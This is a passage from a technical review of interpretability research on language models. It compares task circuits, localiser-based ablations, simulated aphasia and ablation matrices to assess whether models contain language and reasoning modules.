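The broadest comparison tests the prediction that formal tasks share mechanisms of their own. Hanna and colleagues used five models without instruction training: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, and models of about 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task, they ran EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the fewest edges that reached 85% faithfulness. The table gives each circuit's average size as a share of all edges:

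| Task | Example | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | | |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet (are) | 0.71% |
| Gendered pronouns | Maria said that (she) | 0.40% |
| Negative polarity | The customer that the managers liked has (never) | 2.24% |
| Word categories | Roses are a type of (flower) | 4.75% |
| Invented plurals | First, there was one trult. Now there are two (trults) | 2.08% |
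| **Functional** | | |
| Name task | John gave a drink to (Mary) | 3.24% |
| Coloured objects | What color is the textbook? (orange) | 3.00% |
| Entity tracking | Box F contains the (apple) | 4.54% |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 (43 or above) | 1.05% |
| Capitals | France, whose capital, (Paris) | 0.99% |

They also reversed the capitals task, asking for the country instead of the city. These are the median results:

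| Circuits compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The prediction fails when similarity is measured by overlap, because formal circuits overlapped hardly more with one another than with functional circuits. When the researchers grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, greater-than was grouped with the grammar tasks, and word categories with the name task, coloured objects and entity tracking. Some neuroscientists would count word categories as world knowledge, but no one disputes that greater-than is functional. The overlaps were still well above chance, since most simulated random circuits had an overlap below 0.02 with the real ones.

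Every circuit contained every MLP block, and 69% of the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another. These edges spanned all depths of the model, so they are not limited to early processing of the input words. Removing all the common edges from the comparison cut circuit sizes by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Functional and formal circuits may also overlap because the functional tasks use sentences and therefore need grammar. Hanna and colleagues rewrote these tasks without ordinary language, for example turning the greater-than prompt into "1842 < 18". In Llama 3 8B, the overlap with formal circuits stayed low but did not disappear.

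Cross-task faithfulness fits the prediction better. Grouping the tasks by which circuits solved them best put all five formal tasks in one cluster and left the functional tasks outside it. The result held at a threshold of 90% faithfulness. It was clearer still for circuits built from whole components, or from single entries in the components' outputs, instead of edges.

The separation is consistent but small at the level of edges, where the typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues therefore describe a loose collection of formal mechanisms, several combinations of which can solve the same task, and do not claim to have found a single language network like the one in the brain. The evidence from functional tasks is also less reliable, because the models sometimes failed them. Accuracy on the name task was between 55%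 and 79%, and OLMo's accuracy on entity tracking was 42%.

### Arithmetic with and without calculation

Agreement and greater-than prompts differ in vocabulary and format as well as in the ability they need. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) separated ability from vocabulary and format by giving models the same expressions with different instructions. Models had to either calculate 2 * 1 + 3 or spell it out as "two times one plus three". They also had to either calculate from the number words or turn them back into symbols.

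Two further tasks tested structure. In expression parsing, the model had to name the term to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. In sentence parsing, it had to find the main word of the smallest phrase, which is "students" in "many students study" but "study" in "students often study". The remaining tasks were subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, word categories and mathematical word problems.

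The researchers used 500 prompt pairs per task and five models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their main circuits contained the top 2.5% of edges according to EAP-IG. Overlap was generally low, but higher between the two forms of calculation and between spelling out and its reverse. The table shows faithfulness in Qwen3-8B, with each row's circuit tested on each column's task:

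| Circuit | Calculation, digits | Calculation, words | Spelling out | Expression parsing | Sentence parsing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculation, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Expression parsing | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
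| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The clearest result is that writing numbers as words or digits makes little difference. The circuit for calculating with number words scored 0.61 on digit problems, about as well as the digit circuit itself, which scored 0.60. The two parsing circuits transferred poorly to each other, scoring 0.14 and 0.18. The model therefore seems to have no general mechanism for finding structure in both sentences and sums, at least when it is prompted for that structure directly.

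Spelling out and calculating are harder to separate. The spelling circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the calculation circuit's score on the same task. Some transfer is expected, since both tasks require reading the same numbers and symbols. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit also contained unnecessary edges, because the transfer fell when they used the smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness. But this change shrank the spelling circuit, which had originally reached 98%, and a smaller circuit usually recovers less of any task. The fall therefore does not show that the mechanisms are separate.

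Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits. In Qwen3-8B, the digit calculation circuit's scores support this much better than the language circuits' scores do. The calculation circuit scored at most 0.07 on agreement, pronouns and word categories, but the circuits for those three tasks scored 0.23 to 0.29 on digit calculation, roughly 40% to 50% of the calculation circuit's own score. The language circuits scored 0.07 to 0.53 on one another's tasks, with a median of 0.24, so by this measure they were about as useful for calculation as for other language tasks. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the conclusion better, because the language circuits scored 0.17 to 0.34 on digit calculation but had a median of about 0.53 on one another's tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, they scored no more than 0.09 on digit calculation.

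The main tests also scored only the first token of each answer, which is "two" when the task is to spell out 2 * 1 + 3. When Kisako and colleagues scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, most results changed little, but the agreement, pronoun and word-category circuits did worse on expression parsing. Part of their apparent success on that task therefore came from the easier first-token scoring.

Some of the smaller models could not do the tasks reliably. Qwen3-1.7B gave the expected answer to 43% of agreement prompts and 30% of word-category prompts, and Gemma 2 2B solved 41% of the calculations in number words. Accuracy on word problems was between 11% and 37% across the five models. Low accuracy on agreement may partly reflect strict scoring, since other words can also follow "The keys on the cabinet". Strict scoring does not explain wrong sums, because each sum has only one correct answer.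 A circuit traced on sums that a model mostly gets wrong may not be a circuit for arithmetic.

### From low overlap to separate mechanisms

Both studies found low overlap between tasks. Whether this is evidence of separate mechanisms depends on how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of a single task. Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of 0.43 between the capitals task and its reverse. Three versions of the greater-than task (years, prices and number sequences) had overlaps of 0.25 to 0.31 in Llama 3 8B, although earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that their circuits transferred well. An overlap of 0.11 is lower than all of these values, but the difference is much smaller than its difference from the maximum of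 1.

Differences in circuit size lower the maximum possible overlap further. In the study of formal and functional tasks, the pronoun circuit had 0.40% of the edges on average and the word-category circuit had 4.75%. Even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.08. A low overlap between these two formal tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism.

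The overlap between circuits also depends on the size of the units they are made of, so the same model can appear to use one mechanism for every task or a different one for each. Li and Subramani compared circuits for different tasks in Gemma 2 models. At one setting, circuits made of whole components had overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. Circuits made of neurons had overlaps of at most 0.19 in every model they tested, except between two closely related sets of science questions.

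Circuits that perform the same function can also differ because of chance variation in the data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits that models use to grade text. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of one task's data overlapped at least as much, so chance variation did not create the similarity between tasks. But the most important edges varied between the halves even when the components stayed the same. Some of the low edge overlap between tasks may therefore come from the choice of examples.

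Hanna and colleagues argue for cross-task faithfulness because overlap counts every edge equally. Ideally, a measure would weight each edge by its effect, but EAP-IG's estimates are too rough for that. Cross-task faithfulness accounts for importance automatically, since keeping an important edge restores more of the score. Kisako and colleagues likewise suggest that a few influential edges may support several tasks. If so, low overlap would not mean that the mechanisms are independent.

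A circuit can score well on cross-task faithfulness because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer, as Hanna and colleagues point out. A low score is also ambiguous. The two circuits that Merullo and colleagues compared share 78% of their heads, but the name-task circuit lacks the content gatherers. On the coloured objects task, it would probably choose among the three colours almost at random. Its score would be near zero because of one missing step, even though the rest of the procedure is the same.

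## Lesion studies modelled on neuroscience

Comparing circuits gave little support for a single language network inside a model, but another group of studies reports finding one with a functional localiser, a method from brain imaging. A localiser finds the areas of a person's brain that respond more to one condition than to a matched control. To find the language network, neuroscientists compare brain activity while someone reads sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. Areas that process vision respond about equally to both, so the comparison excludes them. Researchers can make the same comparison in a language model, ablate the units it selects, and measure which abilities decline.

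### The language localiser

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every entry in the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer, which makes 131,072 units. For each unit, they used Welch's t-test to compare the size of its activation in the two conditions:

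t = (sentence mean − non-word mean) / √(sentence variance / 240 + non-word variance / 240)

For example, a unit that averages 5 for sentences and 4 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, has a t-value of about 11. The units with the highest positive t-values form the model's "language network".

The researchers ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units in ten models. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, three times per model. They then tested the models twice on grammar and once on broader language understanding. Ablating only the top 0.125% of units lowered scores with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With its top 1% of units ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but after a random ablation it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

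They also tested what the selected units respond to, using a crossed design from neuroscience that separates real words from sentence structure:

| | Sentence structure | No sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Real words** | The speech that the politician prepared | In because new robbery soon |
| **Non-words** | After the bonter melivered the perlen | Was during cusarist fick prell |

The human language network responds most to real sentences and least to unconnected non-words, with the other two conditions in between. The selected units showed a similar pattern on new examples, but random units did not. The difference between sentences and non-words is weak evidence because the researchers had selected the units for that difference. The units' responses to the two intermediate conditions are more informative, as is their weaker response to equations and computer code than to natural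 language.

The ablations do not show that the units serve language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the effects of ablating different units on language tasks, but did not compare language tasks with other tasks. They acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at anything presented in words. It does not show the dissociation between language and other abilities seen in people with global aphasia. Ablating units that every ability depends on would produce the same results.

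### Reasoning and social localisers

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts of two other brain networks. For the multiple demand network, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For the theory of mind network, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They then ablated the top 1% of units from each comparison in ten models, and found evidence of a specialised counterpart of the multiple demand network in three models and of the theory of mind network in four.

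*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on even these mixed results. The study applied the same two localisers to 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, some of which also process images, and added a second control, the units least active during the task. Ablating the most responsive units did not lower scores significantly more than ablating the controls. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units lowered scores the most. On all three social tests, ablating units chosen with arithmetic problems lowered scores more than ablating units chosen with social stories, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had a specialised social network.

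Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the localisers were too narrow, since the arithmetic consisted only of addition and subtraction. That may be right, or the models may have no such networks. A failed localiser is consistent with both explanations.

### The outlier objection

The language result is much more consistent across models, but Hanna and colleagues think it may have a simpler cause. Some units in transformers have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Models depend on these outliers so heavily that rounding their values can ruin performance. A search for large differences in activation may select these outliers, and setting them to zero would then make the model fail at every task.

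The t-test offers some protection against selecting units just because their activations are large, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t unchanged. But it can still select outliers, meaning units with unusually large activations. Suppose one unit averages 5 for sentences and 4 for non-words, while another averages 100 and 99, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two have the same t, but setting the second to zero removes about 20 times as much activation. Random units are a poor control for this, because a random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including any particular outlier.

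Kryvosheieva and colleagues come closest to a reply. They used the same selection method to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. As a check, they took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected units separately from two halves of the data. If outliers drove the selection, the method should have selected the same units both times. The two sets overlapped by only 1.03%, compared with 63% to 95% for real grammatical contrasts. The method therefore responds to the contrast and not just to unusual units. But some of the selected units could still be outliers, and sentences differ from non-word strings in many more ways than they differ from ungrammatical sentences.

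Their ablation results are less reassuring. Zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random ones. The gap was much smaller when the researchers replaced activations with their averages, which lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. In five of the seven models, however, the averages were themselves close to zero, so this is a weak test of whether zeroing causes the damage. The gap also shrank when they zeroed 5% of units, with drops of 15.2 points for the selected units and 12.7 for random ones.

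The objection therefore remains open. A direct test would use sentences and non-words again, compare the selected units with random units of similar activation size, and replace activations with values from other prompts. If the selected units still had a far larger effect than the random ones, outliers could not easily explain the difference.

Comparing several languages avoids part of the problem, because losing a vital outlier should harm performance in all of them. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes ablations of parameters important to English, Chinese and French. Zeroing the top 1% of the parameters in the shared region made the models' predictions worse by several orders of magnitude, but either a language network or a set of outliers would produce this result. Zeroing language-specific parameters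 had more selective effects, which outliers that every language depends on would not explain.

### Artificial aphasia

Several studies in 2026 damaged language models and compared their errors with those of people with aphasia. The studies differ on how similar the errors are.

The most favourable result comes from Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They gave LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, a standard clinical test in which patients name pictures. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Varying the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise produced 4,000 kinds of damage, each repeated with 50 random seeds. A trained classifier sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, related words ("corn" for "peas") and invented words.

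For 97.8% of 278 patients, some damaged version of the model matched at least six of the seven category counts, within the variation expected when a person retakes the test. But the researchers chose the best match for each patient from 200,000 runs. When they drew only five kinds of damage at random, 34.9% of patients had such a match. When they also removed the relationships between categories but kept the range of counts in each, 25.8% still did. So the way the model's errors occur together helps, but much of the success comes from searching a wide range of outcomes.

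Damaged models also too rarely replaced a word with a real word that sounds similar, such as "pair" for "pear". These errors peaked at about 8% of responses in the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% for patients who mainly make them. The location of the damage within a layer did not seem to matter, since restricting the noise to units chosen by a localiser changed the share of good matches by only about one percentage point.

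Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, reached a much more negative conclusion. In five models with about 1 billion parameters each, they zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix in one layer. The models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which covers free writing, comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which symptoms appeared in each answer. The researchers scored 6,000 texts from people in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia:

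| Symptom | Texts from people | Texts from models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in humans and models. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model samples did. Part of the difference in repetition may arise because the models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops.

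These two studies are partly compatible. Yang and colleagues showed that some form of damage can reproduce a patient's error counts on single words, while Roll and colleagues showed that damage does not typically produce aphasia-like text. The studies conflict more directly over which layers cause errors when damaged. In LLaVA, semantic errors came mainly from damage to the middle and later layers, and invented words from damage to the last third. In the smaller models, both kinds of error came mostly from damage to the first half. The models, tasks and types of damage all differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

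*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce two particular syndromes. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained models on transcripts from each group, ranked components by how much they contributed to that training, and then zeroed or scrambled the highest-ranked components in the original models. On the text-based parts of a standard clinical test, this caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than damaging random components. However, the main score measures the overall severity of aphasia, so a lower score cannot show that a model has one syndrome rather than the other.

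*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) raises a further problem. A damaged model may produce text that scores as similar to patients' speech on a simple measure but that experts recognise as machine noise. The study trained a classifier to tell patients' speech from such noise, then used it to search for attention heads whose removal produced aphasia-like stories and instructions. The search reached its target in 38 of 42 settings, while methods based on similarity to transcripts reached it in at most 10. The same classifier guided the search and judged its success, but human experts agreed with 90% of its labels. The heads whose removal produced Broca-like speech overlapped substantially with those for Wernicke-like speech, which counts against a separate module for each syndrome.

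### Dissociations without modules

Even a clear double dissociation would not have proved that the model contains two modules, because two parts that both serve both abilities can produce the same pattern. If ablating part A lowers the agreement score by 10 points and the addition score by 30, and ablating part B lowers them by 25 and 12, then losing A harms addition more and losing B harms agreement more, even though each ability depends on both parts.

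Graded damage can produce "crossed deficits without separate modules", as Roll and colleagues put it. Plaut and Shallice demonstrated this in 1993 with a small neural network that learned to read words. One set of connections led from a word's letters to an approximate meaning, and a second set, the clean-up stage, moved that meaning towards the exact one. Damaging the first set impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the second did the reverse. The network had no separate store for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up stage and came to depend on it more.

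A researcher who saw only the deficits might have inferred one module for concrete words and another for abstract ones. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to test several amounts of damage, since the deficit for concrete words appeared only when the clean-up stage was severely damaged. They also need to vary the properties that might explain the difference. If concrete and abstract words with the same number of features were equally impaired, the deficits would no longer be evidence for separate modules.

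Searching through many lesions can also produce a double dissociation in a model with no organised division of labour. Suppose that random lesions harm addition and agreement equally on average, but that the difference between the two effects varies from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 23 of 1,000 lesions will harm addition at least 10 points more than agreement, and about 23 will do the opposite. Choosing one lesion from each group gives a double dissociation. Testing the chosen lesions on new prompts might not expose the problem, because each lesion may really have the effect measured. A fair control would compare them with the most selective lesions from an equally large random search.

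Researchers must also test each half of the dissociation separately. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports ablations of neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons had no reliably selective effect in 12 of them. The sum of the two effects was still significantly positive in all 17, so testing only the sum would have suggested a dissociation in every model. When the neurons were selected with a different measure, the asymmetry between the languages reversed. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test with another selection method before attributing a dissociation to the model.

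## Ablating each task's circuit and testing every other task

A researcher who looks at enough lesions can find a double dissociation by luck. An ablation matrix leaves less room for such choices. The researcher finds a circuit for each task on a list, ablates each circuit in turn, and measures the model's accuracy on every task each time. These are invented results for three tasks, showing drops in accuracy in percentage points:

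| Circuit ablated | Agreement | Addition | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Addition | 4 | 50 | 8 |
| Capitals | 12 | 10 | 30 |

Agreement loses 40 points without its own circuit, but only 4 without the addition circuit and 12 without the capitals circuit. Li and Subramani summarise such a column with the specificity gap, which is the drop from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits:

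specificity gap for agreement = 40 − (4 + 12) / 2 = 32 points

The gap is 42 points for addition and 21 for capitals, so the average is about 32. Suppose that in another model, all three circuits consist of the same MLP blocks. Ablating any one circuit would lower the score by 40 points on agreement, 50 on addition and 30 on capitals. Each circuit would still be necessary for its task, but all three gaps would be zero.

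Because the gap compares numbers within one column, a task cannot have a large gap merely because it is fragile. Every lesion harms a fragile task, so the damage largely cancels out. The gap does not correct for circuit size, though. If the addition circuit has ten times as many neurons as the others, ablating it may harm addition more than the other ablations do only because it harms every task more.

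### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the largest ablation matrix so far. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, but for many of the tasks no one has used brain scans to check which network people use, so the grouping is partly a hypothesis.

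Each task consists of matched pairs with different answers. One pair changes 86 + 15 to 86 + 16, another changes a rubber duck in a bath to an iron chain in a pool, and a third changes "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost". The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores across all examples and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

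To test whether the neurons for addition matter for division, they ran the model on a problem such as 666 / 18, but gave the addition neurons the activations they would have had on 486 / 18. They left out the diagonal of the matrix, so they never tested a task with its own neurons. Their comparison was between other tasks in the same domain and tasks in other domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
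|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

All six models showed the same overall pattern, although the ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps between tasks largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

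The drop of 25.9 points does not mean that the model needs these neurons that much, because replacing an activation with its value from the other version of the problem both removes the right information and supplies information that favours the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, when Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero instead, the contrast between domains remained, but the losses were small. Accuracy on other tasks in the domain fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the domain, and accuracy elsewhere fell by less than one point.

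The researchers scored neurons only at the last token, so their "language neurons" are mainly those that help choose between answers such as "stand" and "stands". Processing the earlier words of a problem did not count towards a neuron's score. The small effect that ablating these neurons had on reasoning therefore doesn't show that the models can reason without processing language.

### Could the datasets explain the grouping?

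Tasks in one domain have similar wording, so the neurons identified for them might overlap even if the model did no reasoning. Han and colleagues addressed this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It solved both versions of a problem 77% of the time in language but 3% to 9% in the three reasoning domains. Chance is 25%, and GPT-2 scored below it because it usually picked the same answer for both versions.

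In GPT-2, the neurons for different tasks still overlapped 2.67 times as much within domains as between them, compared with about 4.4 times on average in the large models. But this came mostly from the language tasks, and without them the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the grouping by domain depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

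This is useful evidence, but the two kinds of model differ in more than ability. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. A large model from early in its training, before it could do the reasoning tasks, would be a better comparison.

The researchers measured how similar the prompts were using four methods, which ranged from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. Grouping tasks by sentence meaning agreed with the four domains at 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neurons, and the other three methods did worse. Tasks in the same domain also overlapped more than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra overlap was 0.14 standard deviations after accounting for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures, so similar meaning may explain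 a good part of the effect, though not all of it.

These controls covered the prompts but not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks end in a number, and five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word should be singular or plural. Some shared neurons may just make numbers or plural endings more likely in the output. A crossed design could separate this effect from functional specialisation, for instance by adding social problems with numerical answers and arithmetic problems with yes-or-no answers.

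Some pairs also test something other than the domain's main ability. In one physical task, the model must say which of two objects is easier to stack, then which is harder. Both questions require the same physical knowledge, so patching may pick out neurons that respond to whether the question asks for the easier or the harder object.

### Consistent components, specific neurons

Li and Subramani asked whether circuits are specific to a task and whether they are consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across individual examples of the task. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

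For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 20 units and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, the share for that example is 90%.

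The researchers scored the units with both EAP-IG and RelP, and ablated circuits by setting activations to zero:

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits therefore recur across examples but provide little information about any one task. For most tasks, ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance more than ablating random components of the same number and type, so the circuit would pass an ordinary test of necessity. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm.

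Part of the reason is that the circuits for different tasks in Gemma 2 2B could hardly differ. The model has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit has room for about 23. EAP-IG filled nearly all of those places with MLP blocks. The circuits in Llama-3.2-3B had more room for attention heads, but all six still shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the token that begins every text, and the other two attended to whatever mattered in the prompt, such as digits in a sum or names in a story.

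When shared components were excluded from the comparison, only addition had components that mattered mainly for its own task. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

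Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but the neurons that recur make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Unequal circuit sizes do not explain all of the specificity gap, though they could have inflated it. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions had about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about 2,600, yet ablating the smaller circuit reduced performance on those questions more than ablating the larger ones did.

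The name task is an exception to specificity, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a possible reason when they repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with learned features instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across name-task examples had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Low reuse may therefore mean that the model follows one procedure with different contents.

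Features otherwise showed the same trade-off. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components on every task. The main advantage of features was that their circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

High consistency does not indicate competence either. OLMo-2-1B's component circuits were most consistent near the start of training, when its accuracy on addition and the science questions was still close to chance.

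Any single list of a circuit's parts is hard to trust, because changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 at the level of components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, so it is better established than the membership of any particular circuit.

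### How far the two studies conflict

Han and colleagues report a modular organisation, while Li and Subramani warn that interventions on circuits are not precise. The studies differ in almost every choice of method:

| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons | Components, neurons and features |
| Tokens scored | Last token of the prompt | All tokens |
| Combining examples | Add up the scores | Keep units found in at least half of the examples |
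| Size of neuron circuits | 0.1% of neurons | About 1% on average in Gemma 2 2B |
| Main ablation | Activation from the other version | Zero |
| Comparison | Related tasks and unrelated tasks | The same task and other tasks |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 2 to 4 billion parameters |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of units. Han and colleagues studied neurons rather than whole components, and Li and Subramani also found specific circuits when they studied neurons. An MLP block can serve every task while its individual neurons serve different tasks. Han and colleagues found, for example, that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, but that each domain had largely different neurons within those layers.

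The two ways of combining examples can also select different neurons from the same data. Suppose one neuron scores 50 on 30 of 1,000 examples and zero on the rest, while another scores 1 on every example. The totals are 1,500 and 1,000, so adding the scores ranks the first neuron higher, but a rule that requires a neuron to appear in half of the examples excludes the first neuron. Han and colleagues did not measure how often their neurons recur, so their results are compatible with low consistency. A set of neurons can matter for a domain overall even if each problem uses a different part of the set.

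In both studies, larger circuits were less specific. As Han and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Li and Subramani's average gap for neurons under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they raised the share of neurons kept per example from 10% to 30%. The highest-scoring neurons were the most specific in both, and larger circuits added neurons that many tasks use.

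The type of ablation seems to make little difference. Li and Subramani got similar results with average activations, and the contrast between domains in Qwen2.5-32B appeared with both averages and zeros. But the damage to other tasks varies greatly between the two models. In Gemma 2 2B, most tasks lost between 26% and 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were ablated, whereas zeroing another domain's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by less than one point. Larger circuits and smaller models could both contribute to this difference. The choice of tasks could too, since three of Li and Subramani's six tasks use the same multiple-choice format.

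Finally, a specificity gap shows that a circuit matters more for its own task than for others, while Han and colleagues tested whether a circuit also matters for related tasks. Li and Subramani's six tasks can hardly test this. The clearest related pair is the two sets of science questions, whose neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, far more than any other pair's.

Both studies therefore support some specialisation among neurons, but neither shows that a fixed group of neurons carries out a task across different examples. No one has measured this consistency in the larger models.

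### What "modular" means when tasks share an eighth of their neurons

If two tasks in the same domain had 1,000 neurons each, an overlap of 12.9% would mean they shared about 229. Two tasks of that size from different domains would share about 58, and two random sets of neurons would share about one. Sharing is therefore far above chance both within and between domains. Even within a domain, about three-quarters of each task's neurons are not in the other task's set.

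A module in the strong sense would be a set of neurons that every task in a domain uses and other tasks do not. Pairwise overlaps cannot establish that such a set exists, because addition might share 229 neurons with division and a different 229 with logic, leaving none common to all three. A network is modular in a weaker sense if its tasks form groups that share more neurons within each group than between groups. Han and colleagues' results support this weaker claim.

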